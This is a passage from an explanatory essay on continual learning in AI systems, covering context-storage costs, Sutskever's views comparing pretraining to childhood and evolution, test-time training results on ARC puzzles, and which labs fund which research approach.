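A longer context would not easily solve the problem. If a person hears 20,000 words a day, a year's worth is about 10 million tokens. At the 320 kilobytes per token that Patel calculated for Llama 3, storing them would take about 3 terabytes, more than 20 times the size of the model's weights. Newer designs may need less, but the storage would still grow with every word, whereas a brain has roughly the same number of synapses after a year of listening. Summaries take less space, but they discard most of the detail and preserve only what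 the model can put into words.

Sutskever doubts that pretraining has any human counterpart, but says it is meant to stand in for both evolution and roughly the first 15 years of life. He thinks a 15-year-old has much less knowledge than a model, but that the knowledge is deeper. If pretraining covers childhood as well as evolution, in-context learning corresponds only to what a person learns in an afternoon. A deployed model has no good counterpart to the slow learning that turns a new employee into an experienced one.

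Most of the 2026 evidence on continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after its release, concerns memory within one task. OpenAI's two settings and the second ARC harness helped models remember what they had already worked out, and raised scores greatly. In another test, where Astra could write and run code, it built a new set of tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program to check its predictions, and kept notes in files. Files can outlast a session, so they might let a system accumulate skills without changing its weights. But the results don't show whether Astra's experience of one game helped with the next. A simple test would be to let a model play all 55 hidden games in a row and keep its files, then compare its efficiency on the last games with that of a fresh copy.

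Some systems do change their weights while they work on a problem, a method called test-time training. It reached 53.5% on the first puzzle test in the foundation's 2024 competition, and the 2025 winner used it with a small model to score 24% on the harder second test. Because these systems trained on the few examples in each puzzle, they narrow the difference between in-context learning and training. Adapting to one puzzle is still much easier than adding skills for years without damaging old ones or, like Dohare and Sutton's networks, losing the ability to learn.

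### What each comparison recommends, and who is paying for it

| Comparison | What it recommends | Who is investing |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | More and broader data, larger models | OpenAI, for GPT-6 Astra, and the other large developers |
| Architecture search | New layouts that need less data | Mostly academic groups, such as Zador's |
| Meta-learning | Better learning rules, training signals and lifelong learning | Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, Sutton's Oak Lab and Google DeepMind, in its search for learning rules |

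Pretraining has received most of the money because companies knew that more data and computation would give a better model, while research might give nothing. Sutskever expects this to change because the supply of text is finite. He thinks some companies may already use more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

That spending is hard to assign to one comparison. Sutskever says the companies have teams that only build new environments, which are tasks with checkable results that a model can practise on. If practice on many environments makes a model quicker at learning unfamiliar ones, the work serves as an outer loop for meta-learning. If it only adds one skill after another, it is closer to pretraining. Sutskever suspects it is closer to pretraining, partly because teams choose environments that resemble the tests they want to do well on. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores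 gives some support to the meta-learning comparison, as long as the games were unfamiliar to the models.

Architecture has had less attention. *ARC-AGI-3* says that language models improved from 2019 to 2024 through more data and computation, with no further changes to the transformer. Yet finding new architectures needn't take much computation. Sutskever recalls that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 processors, equal to about two of today's. He says that proving an idea takes far less computation than building the best system with it.

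Sutskever's company has raised $3 billion to test that belief. Patel objected that developers such as OpenAI reportedly spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that they spread this over many projects and products. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) remarks that little else is known about the company, so outsiders can't yet judge its method. The product he describes would resemble a very able 15-year-old learning a job, and it would have to keep what it learned. He would be right about the value of a better learning method if such a system made far fewer mistakes after six months in a job than in its first week, without its developer retraining it.
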